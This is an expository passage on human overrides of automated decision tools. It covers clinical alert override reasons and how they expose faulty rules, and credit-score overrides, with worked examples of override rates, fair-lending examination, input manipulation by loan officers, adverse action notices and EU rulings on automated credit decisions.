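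**Timing.** Alerts do well on timing because the software stores the reason as the clinician responds. But clinicians may have to give a reason too early. The kidney alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart and blocked further work until the doctor responded. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". A reason can also be stored with the wrong alert. If any alert in a prescribing session was critical, the older VA system asked for one comment and stored it with every alert from that session.

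An override reason chosen from a menu is therefore good evidence that someone responded to the alert at a particular time, but much weaker evidence of why they overrode it. Before relying on a reason such as "will monitor", an investigator should check that the relevant test was ordered.

### Whether the override was right

The accuracy of an override reason is separate from the soundness of the decision. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. In Seoul, Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of doctors' responses appropriate, mainly because only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient's condition, so following an alert would usually have been a mistake.

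These judgments are uncertain. Park and colleagues measured agreement among their reviewers on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well.

Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts alone. These ranges are probably wide partly because each study used its own criteria. Slight and colleagues, for example, classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate before they opened any charts, so an override made for an unusual but good reason would still have counted as inappropriate. In another study of outpatient alerts from the same years, 2009 to 2011, only 12% of interaction overrides were rated appropriate.

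A high override rate alone does not show whether clinicians are careless or the alerts are useless. The type of alert gives some indication. Reviewers approved at least 63.4% of allergy overrides in every study that rated them, but when the alerts were about drugs for older patients, they approved between 14.3% and 57% of overrides.

### Complaints that exposed broken alerts

The strongest case for collecting override reasons in free text is that they can be used to repair software. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reading override comments noticed that some of them sounded angry. Nobody had been using the comments to check the alerts. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the complaints were justified.

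Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. Aaron read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules, 4,868 in total, and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if the logic missed an important fact in the chart. A second researcher reviewed her classifications. They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable rules and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of all rules in use.

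Three of the faults show how much a short comment can reveal:

- One rule warned about low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. A clinician objected that the patient's potassium was 4.3, well above the cutoff of 3.0. The rule was misfiring whenever the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged sample, in place of a number. After the repair, the rule fired 474 times a week, down from 977.
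- Another recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one. A clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class that the rule did not include. Another user had typed only "you are stupid".
- A third asked for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine. Clinicians pointed out that some of these patients were using it as eye drops, which don't require the tests. The rule had not checked how the patient took the drug.

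A menu might have offered "inaccurate warning" in each case, which would have told engineers that something was wrong but not where to look.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules automatically. A random 20 of the 120 rules would have included about 12 faulty ones. Ranking the rules by how often their alerts drew comments put only 8 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained irritated words or punctuation put 16 there, and a simple statistical classifier, trained on comments that Aaron had labeled by hand, put 17 there. Partners decided that the classifier was not worth the work. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so staff could read them all, and the team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email of them with the cranky ones highlighted.

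The 27% figure counts a rule as broken after a single wrong firing, so some of the 62 may have worked nearly all the time. But the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which were probably faulty too. Comments also cannot reveal an alert that failed to appear, because there is no window to type in.

The method worked because the clinicians' claims were easy to check. A chart shows whether a patient takes carvedilol, and a rule lists the drugs it checks for. Reasons for rejecting a machine-learning prediction are harder to test. If a nurse in San Diego answers "no infection suspected" to the neural network's sepsis alert, there is no written rule to check that answer against. The hospital would have to track the outcomes of many such patients to learn whether the nurses or the model tended to be right.

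Larger hospitals may have too many comments to read. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model since superseded, to summarize why clinicians had rejected eight alerts, based on 3,919 comments. Two doctors summarized the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the doctors' for completeness (3.4 out of 5 against 2.7) and about the same for clarity and accuracy. The researchers found no invented content in GPT-4's summaries.

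Summaries make it practical to review override comments in bulk, but a summary of common reasons might leave out the one comment that identifies a fault. Summaries also repeat what clinicians wrote without checking it against the charts, and that check let Aaron and colleagues tell a broken rule from an annoying one. Free text also poses a privacy risk. Wright and colleagues chose not to collect it from their ten organizations because earlier work had found patient information, and sometimes passwords, in it.

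### Who reads the reasons

Clinicians sometimes write override reasons as if a colleague will read them. In Wright and colleagues' data, 52,886 overrides had a reason that placed responsibility elsewhere, such as "defer to pharmacist", but the software does not necessarily notify the pharmacist. In the older VA system, the reasons reached the pharmacists who checked each prescription, but researchers with pharmacy training rated only 20% of the responses to critical alerts as useful for that check, or about 43% excluding blank responses.

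The people who maintain the alerts may not see the reasons either. Thomas and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed VA specialists and analyzed how the department manages the alert rules in its newer Oracle record system. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. The software tracks how often each rule fires and how often clinicians override it, but no group is responsible for monitoring those data. The staff usually learn that a rule is broken when a clinician voluntarily files a support ticket. They get no feedback from the VA's investigations of patient harm, even when a rule directly caused the harm.

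Some hospitals look for faults themselves. Partners has its daily email, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a project that reviewed pop-up alerts and found, for example, one meant for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Thomas and colleagues recommend that the VA formally assign responsibility for the rules, including collecting clinicians' feedback and measuring whether each rule works. With the current staff, each person would be responsible for at least 1,000 rules.

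The VA keeps its detailed audit tables for only 30 days. After that, only a simple log of which pop-ups appeared remains. The department documents why it approved each rule but does not link that document to the running rule. If a patient complains two months after an override, investigators may be able to establish that an alert appeared but not why it fired.

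## Overrides of credit scores and how lenders monitor them

A credit score's recommendation is easier to establish than a sepsis alert's. The lender sets a cutoff, so anyone who has the score, the cutoff and the final decision can tell whether the lender followed the model. Bank regulators have treated overrides as something to count since at least the 1990s. The statistical models involved range from points-based scorecards to machine learning.

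### High-side and low-side rates

A lender makes a high-side override when it refuses an applicant whose score passes the cutoff, and a low-side override when it approves one whose score fails. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defined the high-side rate as refusals above the cutoff divided by all applicants who scored above it, and the low-side rate as approvals below the cutoff divided by all applicants who scored below it.

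Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and sets the cutoff at 620:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 620 or more | 6,580 | 420 (high-side) | 7,000 |
| Score below 620 | 240 (low-side) | 2,760 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,820 | 3,180 | 10,000 |

The lender refused 420 of the 7,000 applicants with passing scores, a high-side override rate of 6%, and approved 240 of the 3,000 with failing scores, a low-side rate of 8%. The combined rate is 660 out of 10,000, or 6.6%. It is less useful because it would stay the same if the lender refused 200 more applicants with passing scores and approved 200 fewer with failing ones.

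The bulletin also sorted overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule management has set for certain kinds of application. An informational override depends on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the same bank, and an intuitive one depends on "gut feeling". Informational and intuitive overrides are both judgmental, because someone decides on them case by case.

Policy overrides count as overrides under some definitions but not others. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, treats a refusal as a high-side override only if the applicant met the cutoff and every other criterion the lender applies systematically. Suppose 220 applicants with passing scores had debts above a fixed limit, and the lender refused all of them. The 1997 formula includes those refusals, but the handbook's definition excludes them, which leaves 200 overrides among 6,780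 applicants and cuts the high-side rate from 6% to about 3%. If the lender had waived the debt limit and approved one of the 220, the handbook would class that approval as a low-side override even though the applicant's score passed.

Lenders can also leave overrides uncounted by using two cutoffs. Some banks sent applicants in a middle band of scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override count. The 1997 bulletin called this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the cutoff, so that every approval within the band would count as a low-side override. Without that correction, the statistics omit the marginal applicants, whose cases depend most on human judgment.

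### What fair-lending examiners look for

US law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex, religion and certain other characteristics. An override is an obvious place to look for such treatment, since it is where a person can depart from a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to Group A and 2,000 to Group B, a racial minority:

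| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the cutoff | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed but refused | 300 | 120 |
| High-side rate | 5% | 12% |
| Failed the cutoff | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Failed but approved | 200 | 40 |
| Low-side rate | 10% | 4% |

The lender refused applicants with passing scores more than twice as often in Group B as in Group A, and made exceptions for applicants with failing scores less than half as often. The combined override rates, 6.25% for Group A and 8% for Group B, would have hidden most of this difference. But the overrides account for little of the gap in approvals. If the lender had always followed the score, it would have approved 75% of Group A and 50% of Group B. With the overrides, it approved about 74% and 46%.

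Different override rates do not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways the score leaves out. The OCC's examiners can test for discrimination with a statistical model or by comparing individual files. Suppose the lender approved a Group A applicant with a score of 585 because of a large savings balance. The examiner would look for refused Group B applicants who scored 585 or more and also had large savings. For a high-side override, such as refusing a Group B applicant with a score of 660 because of a short work history, the examiner would look for approved Group A applicants who scored 660 or less and had equally short histories. The lender then has to explain any matches.

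*Fair Lending*, a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual, describes nearly the same comparison. Both agencies have examiners obtain the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type, the cutoffs in force and the reasons for them, and any guidance to employees on when they may depart from the score. The OCC's list also covers who has authority to override, how the bank documents each decision, and what reports it produces on override activity.

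The OCC also lists signs that staff have enough discretion to discriminate, including excessive overrides, several criteria for overriding with no indication of which matters most, and frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as the reason. The Harvard-affiliated prescribers described earlier often had a plausible clinical reason when they chose "other". An examiner who finds "other" in a loan file has less evidence of the actual reason than a reviewer with a patient's chart, unless the underwriter kept separate notes.

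These comparisons concern disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently. They would not reveal a policy override, such as a strict debt limit, that the lender applies evenly but that excludes far more of Group B. That would be a question of disparate impact. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its handbook in July 2025.

### What repayment can test

A lender can check its low-side overrides by waiting to see whether the borrowers repay. According to the 1997 bulletin, a borrower's creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Suppose the model predicted that 12% of the 240 low-side borrowers, or about 29, would default, but only 14 do. The underwriters may have picked out the safest of the applicants who failed the cutoff, or the model may have overestimated the risk for everyone in that score range. The lender can't easily tell which,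 because it refused the other 2,760 applicants. If borrowers who scored slightly above 620 also default less than predicted, the model probably overestimates the risk.

High-side overrides leave no repayment outcome, so if the underwriters were wrong about most of the 420 people they refused, the lender's own records will not show that it lost good customers. Credit bureau data on loans those people took out elsewhere can help somewhat, although the terms may have differed and some of the people may not have borrowed. A more direct method is to lend to people the lender would normally refuse. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* reports that some high-volume lenders briefly approved every applicant, with low credit limits for those they would otherwise have turned down.

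This asymmetry could bias what a lender learns. Losses on low-side overrides appear in its accounts, so it has evidence for restricting those overrides. It has no comparable evidence against unnecessary high-side refusals, which mostly harm the refused applicants. The asymmetry also helps explain why examiners investigate high-side overrides by comparing files, since refused loans produce no defaults to compare.

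### What a high override rate indicates about the model

Regulators have drawn different conclusions from a high override rate. The 1997 bulletin focused mainly on undisciplined staff. It warned that excessive overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model. It told banks to set maximum override rates, track the results of overrides by the reason given, and phase out those that had not proved effective, but it allowed for a temporary rise while staff gained confidence in a new system.

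In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and FDIC (2024) reproduces the text. The guidance treated any override as a sign that the model had limitations or was not performing as intended in some respect. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides turned out. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model's results, the model often needed revision or redevelopment.

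The two documents are compatible, because a high override rate can come from a poor model, careless underwriters or both. Checking whether overrides improve results helps to distinguish these causes, but a lender can do this only for the loans it made. Neither the bank nor its regulator can calculate whether the underwriters did better than the model on the 420 high-side refusals in the example.

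On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. It still advises banks to compare model outputs with actual outcomes and to use feedback from the people who work with a model, and a bank could do both by studying overrides. But the agencies say they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin, which contained the formulas for the two override rates.

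The fair-lending procedures do not depend on either withdrawn document, so a US bank that stopped counting overrides for model monitoring would still have trouble answering a fair-lending examiner who asked for the numbers. But those examiners check whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, and a bank that made overrides even-handedly could satisfy them even if most of those overrides were wrong.

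### Ratings under Basel and EU rules

International rules are stricter for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Such a bank rates each borrower, and a better rating usually means the bank needs less capital. An analyst who improves a rating by hand can therefore make the bank look safer than it is.

The Basel Framework, the international standard for bank regulation, requires these banks to monitor cases in which a person overrode a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. They must specify who can approve such changes, identify the overrides, and track their performance separately. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation imposes similar duties and also requires banks to record who was responsible for each override and analyze how each person's overridden loans later performed. A bank that complies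 should be able to tell whether a particular analyst's upgrades default more often than the model predicted.

An override of a rating is often easier to evaluate than an override of an approval. If an analyst lowers a borrower's rating and the bank still lends, perhaps at a higher interest rate, the bank can later compare the borrower's repayment with both ratings. It can test upgrades the same way. Repayment data is missing only when the new rating leads the bank to refuse the loan.

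### Overrides in mortgage data

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires US lenders to report data on mortgage applications to the government. Since 2018, most large lenders that run an application through an automated underwriting system have had to report which system they used, its recommendation, and their own decision. An outsider can use this data to see where lender and algorithm differed, without access to any lender's override log.

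Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of these data for 2018 and 2019. Their main sample contained nearly 9 million applications for standard 30-year loans that had gone through a system run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These systems combine statistical models of default with eligibility rules, and cannot use race, ethnicity or neighborhood. Lenders do not have to follow the systems' recommendations.

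Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. If every lender had followed the automated recommendation, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues then measured how much of the gap in lenders' refusals remained among increasingly similar applicants:

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap in refusals |
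|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| With the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also similar in credit score, debt, income, loan and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

Part of the reduction in the last row comes from overlays, which are lenders' own standards that are stricter than the automated system's. They resemble policy overrides. For example, a lender might require a higher credit score from everyone, which leads it to refuse more Black applicants because their scores are lower on average.

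The remaining gap of 1 to 2 points appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants the system had recommended, and more likely to approve White applicants it had not recommended. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, but much weaker. Munnell and colleagues' study of lending in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

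Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining gap overstates discrimination, because lenders see facts that HMDA omits, such as cash reserves. They have two main pieces of evidence. First, the automated systems, which are blind to race, were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants with the same reported characteristics, so Black applicants probably looked riskier on factors missing from the data. Second, among the 100 largest lenders, those that refused more White applicants than expected also had larger unexplained gaps for minorities, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. This pattern would be expected if strict lenders were enforcing tougher standards on the missing factors.

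The argument is less complete for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The automated systems' recommendations showed almost no unexplained gap for either group, but lenders' refusal rates were still 1 percentage point higher for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points higher for Asian applicants than for similar White applicants. Any hidden risk would have to lie mostly in things that the systems don't consider or that emerged later, such as how well applicants could document their income. When lenders gave reasons for the unexplained refusals, they often cited unverified information or an incomplete application. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly because lenders gave minority applicants less help with their paperwork.

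Some mismatches in HMDA data reflect new information about the application rather than disagreement with the model. A system may recommend approving an application based on the stated income and an expected house price. If the income cannot be verified or the appraisal comes in low, the lender may refuse a loan that the system would also have rejected with the corrected figures. Distinguishing these refusals from an underwriter's disagreement with the model would require the inputs at each stage.

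### Inputs changed until the score passes

At some lenders, staff cannot override the score, but they enter the data used to calculate it. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A statistical model rated each applicant from 1, the best, to 24. The system rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff. Loan officers could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the applicant's details and request another rating. Their bonuses depended on the number, size and terms of the loans they made, and were unaffected by defaults.

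One application from May 2009 shows how this worked. The customer wanted €4,000, and the cutoff at the time was 11.

1. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, and the system rejected the application.
2. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000. The rating improved to 11, which was good enough.
3. The officer rejected the application by hand and corrected the debts to €19,000. The rating fell below the cutoff again.
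4. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. A reviewer would have seen a customer with debts of €10,000, a passing rating and a loan officer who agreed with the model. Berg and colleagues could reconstruct the steps only because one risk management system had archived every attempt. Most loan officers did not know about the archive, and the bank's own risk managers had rarely used it.

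Officers made 1.83 attempts per application on average. Repeated attempts could be honest corrections of typing errors, so Berg and colleagues looked at which applications had them. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11, so applicants with an initial rating of 12, who had previously passed, now failed. Attempts per application rose by an average of 0.83 for these applicants but barely changed for those rated 11 or better. Typing errors would not have become more common only at the ratings that had just stopped passing.

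Default rates also suggest manipulation. After the change, 10.1% of loans with a final rating of 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% after one or two. Before the change, when the cutoff was 14, the figures for loans with a final rating of 14 were 12.2% and 7.1%. Ratings further from the cutoff showed no such difference. The first rating predicted default but later changes to it did not, which suggests that the revised ratings were usually no more accurate. Default was more likely when officers made their attempts in quick succession, and when they lowered the debts or expenses recorded for a customer. Debts and expenses are easier to falsify than income, because an officer can leave out a debt but needs a document to add a salary.

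None of this proves that any particular officer lied about a customer, and some of the repeated attempts were surely corrections. But an override log at this bank would have been empty. The Basel requirement to monitor altered inputs is aimed at this kind of problem, but a bank can monitor them only if it stores every run of the model. OCC examiners have a partial substitute. They compare 50 refused minority applicants who scored slightly below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored slightly above it. They check whether staff recorded both groups' details in the same way and gave them the same help. If officers had altered details to raise only some applicants above the cutoff, the comparison might reveal it, provided the original documents were still in the file.

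### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a US student loan company, allowed overrides and allegedly had no system for recording them. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The payment settled several claims, including one that a model Earnest used had a variable that penalized Black and Hispanic applicants, so it is unclear how much of the sum related to overrides.

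The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement agreement with Earnest, describes how the company allegedly made lending decisions. Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the recommendation on both approval and price. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but it didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model's score called for a higher rate. The Attorney General alleged that some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes, and that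 internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases.

Missing records of this kind can also affect later models. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a newer model, at least in part, to replicate earlier lending decisions that were arbitrary and unfair. If a lender has not recorded which past decisions were overrides, its engineers can't easily remove them from the data or check whether they were sound before training a model on them.

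The agreement requires Earnest to document every decision in which a person exercises judgment about an applicant's creditworthiness, and to keep the records for at least four years. Earnest must review those decisions every year and have controls to ensure that overrides of scores or prices do not break fair-lending law. For each application, it must also store the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, the decision, and any price offered. If it made the loan, it must also record whether the borrower fell behind or defaulted.

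With those data Earnest could calculate both override rates and test its low-side overrides against repayment. The agreement does not explicitly require it to do either, or to keep inputs that staff later replaced. A lender could store one set of inputs and one prediction per application, as the European bank's official systems did, and still have no record of earlier failed attempts.

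## Reasons told to loan applicants and reasons kept on file

When a lender refuses a loan, the factors that lowered the model's score, the underwriter's reason for refusing, and the reason given to the applicant can all differ. For example, high credit card balances may have lowered the score, the underwriter may have worried about a recent job change, and the letter may cite a short credit history. The applicant sees only the letter, and anyone who wants to check it needs the lender's file.

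### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice. The notice must give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones and must be specific. Under Regulation B, "internal policy" and failure to reach the minimum score do not count as reasons.

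The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must disclose a principal factor even if the connection with repayment is unclear, as it might be with the age of the applicant's car.

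Where the reasons must come from depends on how the lender reached the refusal:

| How the lender refused | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score | Factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score, then an underwriter refused | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
| The score fell in a gray band, and an underwriter refused after a review | Both |
| An underwriter decided without a score | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
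| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | That factor |

The commentary does not directly address an applicant who fails the score, is considered for an exception and doesn't get one. The score caused the refusal, but the underwriter also had a reason for not making an exception. Giving the applicant reasons from both the score and the underwriter's decision would resemble the gray-band rule.

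A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can require the lender to disclose a credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA to give reasons for the refusal. One letter may therefore contain both lists, and an applicant could easily mistake the factors that lowered the score for the reasons for the refusal.

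### An applicant who passes the score

Suppose a lender has a cutoff of 620 and no gray band. An applicant scores 655, and most of the points she lost were for high card balances. The underwriter sees that she started her job six weeks ago and refuses the loan for that reason, which makes the decision a high-side override.

"Length of employment" would be a lawful reason. "Credit card balances" would be misleading, because the applicant passed the score despite her balances and the underwriter did not refuse her over them. She might pay off her cards, apply again the next month and be refused for the same undisclosed reason. The lender could give the misleading reason unintentionally if its software filled in every refusal letter with the weakest factors in the score, even when an underwriter had made the decision.

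The wording of the letter does not settle whether it is accurate. An underwriter may cite a factor that the score also used, as long as the underwriter reviewed it. If this underwriter had read the applicant's card statements and refused her because her debts were rising, "credit card balances" would have been lawful. To tell the two cases apart, the file needs:

- the score as shown, with the cutoff and any gray band in force that day (with a gray band from 620 to 660, her letter would have needed reasons from both the score and the review);
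- the underwriter's identity and reason, written before the letter went out;
- the documents the underwriter reviewed;
- the letter as sent, and whether a person or software chose its reasons.

Even a complete file can contain a false reason, and a fair-lending examiner may discover it only by comparing the file with those of similar applicants.

### Drawing reasons from a score

With a points-based scorecard, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The commentary accepts two averages, one for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff and one for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose another applicant scores 600 and fails:

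| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 200 | 205 | 250 |
| Card balances | 130 | 160 | 165 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 140 | 170 |
| Time in job | 120 | 120 | 125 |
| Total | 600 | 625 | 710 |

The applicant falls furthest short on card balances (30 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment history (50 points) when compared with all applicants. Length of credit history is a shortfall only in the second comparison. Both methods are lawful, so two lenders with the same scorecard could send this applicant different reasons.

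A machine-learning model may have no fixed number of points for each factor, because the effect of one variable can depend on the others. Lenders can instead estimate each variable's contribution after the model has produced its score, commonly by calculating Shapley values. This method starts with the model's prediction for a typical applicant and replaces that applicant's details with the real applicant's, one variable at a time, measuring how far each replacement moves the prediction. Since the order of replacement affects the result, the method averages over all possible orders.

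Suppose a typical applicant has a 5% risk of default and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. Either high card balances or a short credit history alone would raise the risk to 7%, but together they raise it to 15%. Card balances add 2 percentage points if they are counted first and 8 if they are counted second, for an average of 5. Credit history also averages 5. A notice that listed both would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn that fixing either one would have been enough for approval.

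The method can also put the wrong reason first. For example, a model might have eight overlapping measures of card debt that each add 1 point of risk, while time at the current address adds 3. If the lender ranks the variables separately, time at address comes first, although card debt added 8 points in total. Grouping the eight measures solves this, but the lender has to choose the groups. As with the scorecard, the results also depend on whom the lender treats as typical.

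These problems are harder to notice in large models. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of auto lenders, some of which used models with more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked that their methods for selecting reasons were accurate, and examiners told them to test those methods. One possible test is to change the factors named in a notice to typical values and run the model again. If the predicted risk barely changes, the reasons are doubtful. A lender can do this for an old refusal only if it kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model.

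### What remains of the federal guidance on AI

The CFPB had issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) barred lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. Circular 2023-03 concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), lenders using AI often could not rely on that checklist. A model may use data that no phrase on the form describes, and the nearest phrase could then misstate the reason.

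The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that both circulars were withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal notice (CFPB, 2025), which also covers many other documents, describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and bars the agency from enforcing or relying on the documents while it reviews them. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade magazine column, describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same content as the 2022 one. The CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no such circular, but the page may not cover circulars, or the column may have the number wrong.

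Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, none of which exempts complex models. The withdrawal did weaken the basis for requiring lenders to validate their explanation methods, since the CFPB's examiners had cited the 2022 circular for that requirement. A lender with an untested method still risks sending inaccurate reasons, but it is harder to argue that failing to test is itself a violation. NCLC (2025), a guide from the National Consumer Law Center, explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

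Federal examiners may now find fewer inaccurate notices because the CFPB is cutting examinations by at least half, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026). The agency is still checking adverse action notices as part of its work on "debanking", in which banks improperly deny people services, for example because of their politics.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), proposed in November 2025 and adopted in April 2026, also amends Regulation B itself. It removes liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups. It does not change the section on adverse action notices or its commentary. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the amendments took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others are challenging them in court but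 did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments run until January 2027.

The amendments could make the underwriter's reason more important as evidence. Under the new rule, an ECOA discrimination claim must show different treatment or criteria that the lender intended as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. According to the revised commentary, scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment, but it could occur where a lender combines a score with individual discretion, as in an override.

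### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The regulation also entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score could itself be such a decision. A lender had refused credit to a German consumer because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

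The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, applicants could be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender might not know and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court returned the case to the German court in Wiesbaden, which, according to Michalsons, had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

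The ruling rested on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement in the decisions made no difference because people nearly always followed the score.

Override records are the obvious evidence for such a finding. The most relevant figure is the low-side override rate. It was 8% in the previous section's example, so a failing score led to refusal in 92% of cases. The Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all".

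A low override rate does not prove that the score determined the decisions. Underwriters might have examined every application and independently refused the same people, because applicants with low scores often have other problems too. Comparing applicants close to the cutoff helps distinguish the two cases. If a lender approves 90% of those just above it and 15% of those just below, the score is probably determining the decisions, because the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If the approval rate rises gradually with the score and doesn't jump at the cutoff, underwriters are probably forming their own view.

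The records can also mislead. At the European bank where loan officers changed applicants' details until the rating passed, the official data would show officers always following the model. A credit agency's duties depend on what the override records show, but the lender holds those records. The agency may not know whether a particular lender relies on its score so heavily that the score effectively decides the loan, and the applicant is even less likely to know.

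In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her right of access against the company's interests.

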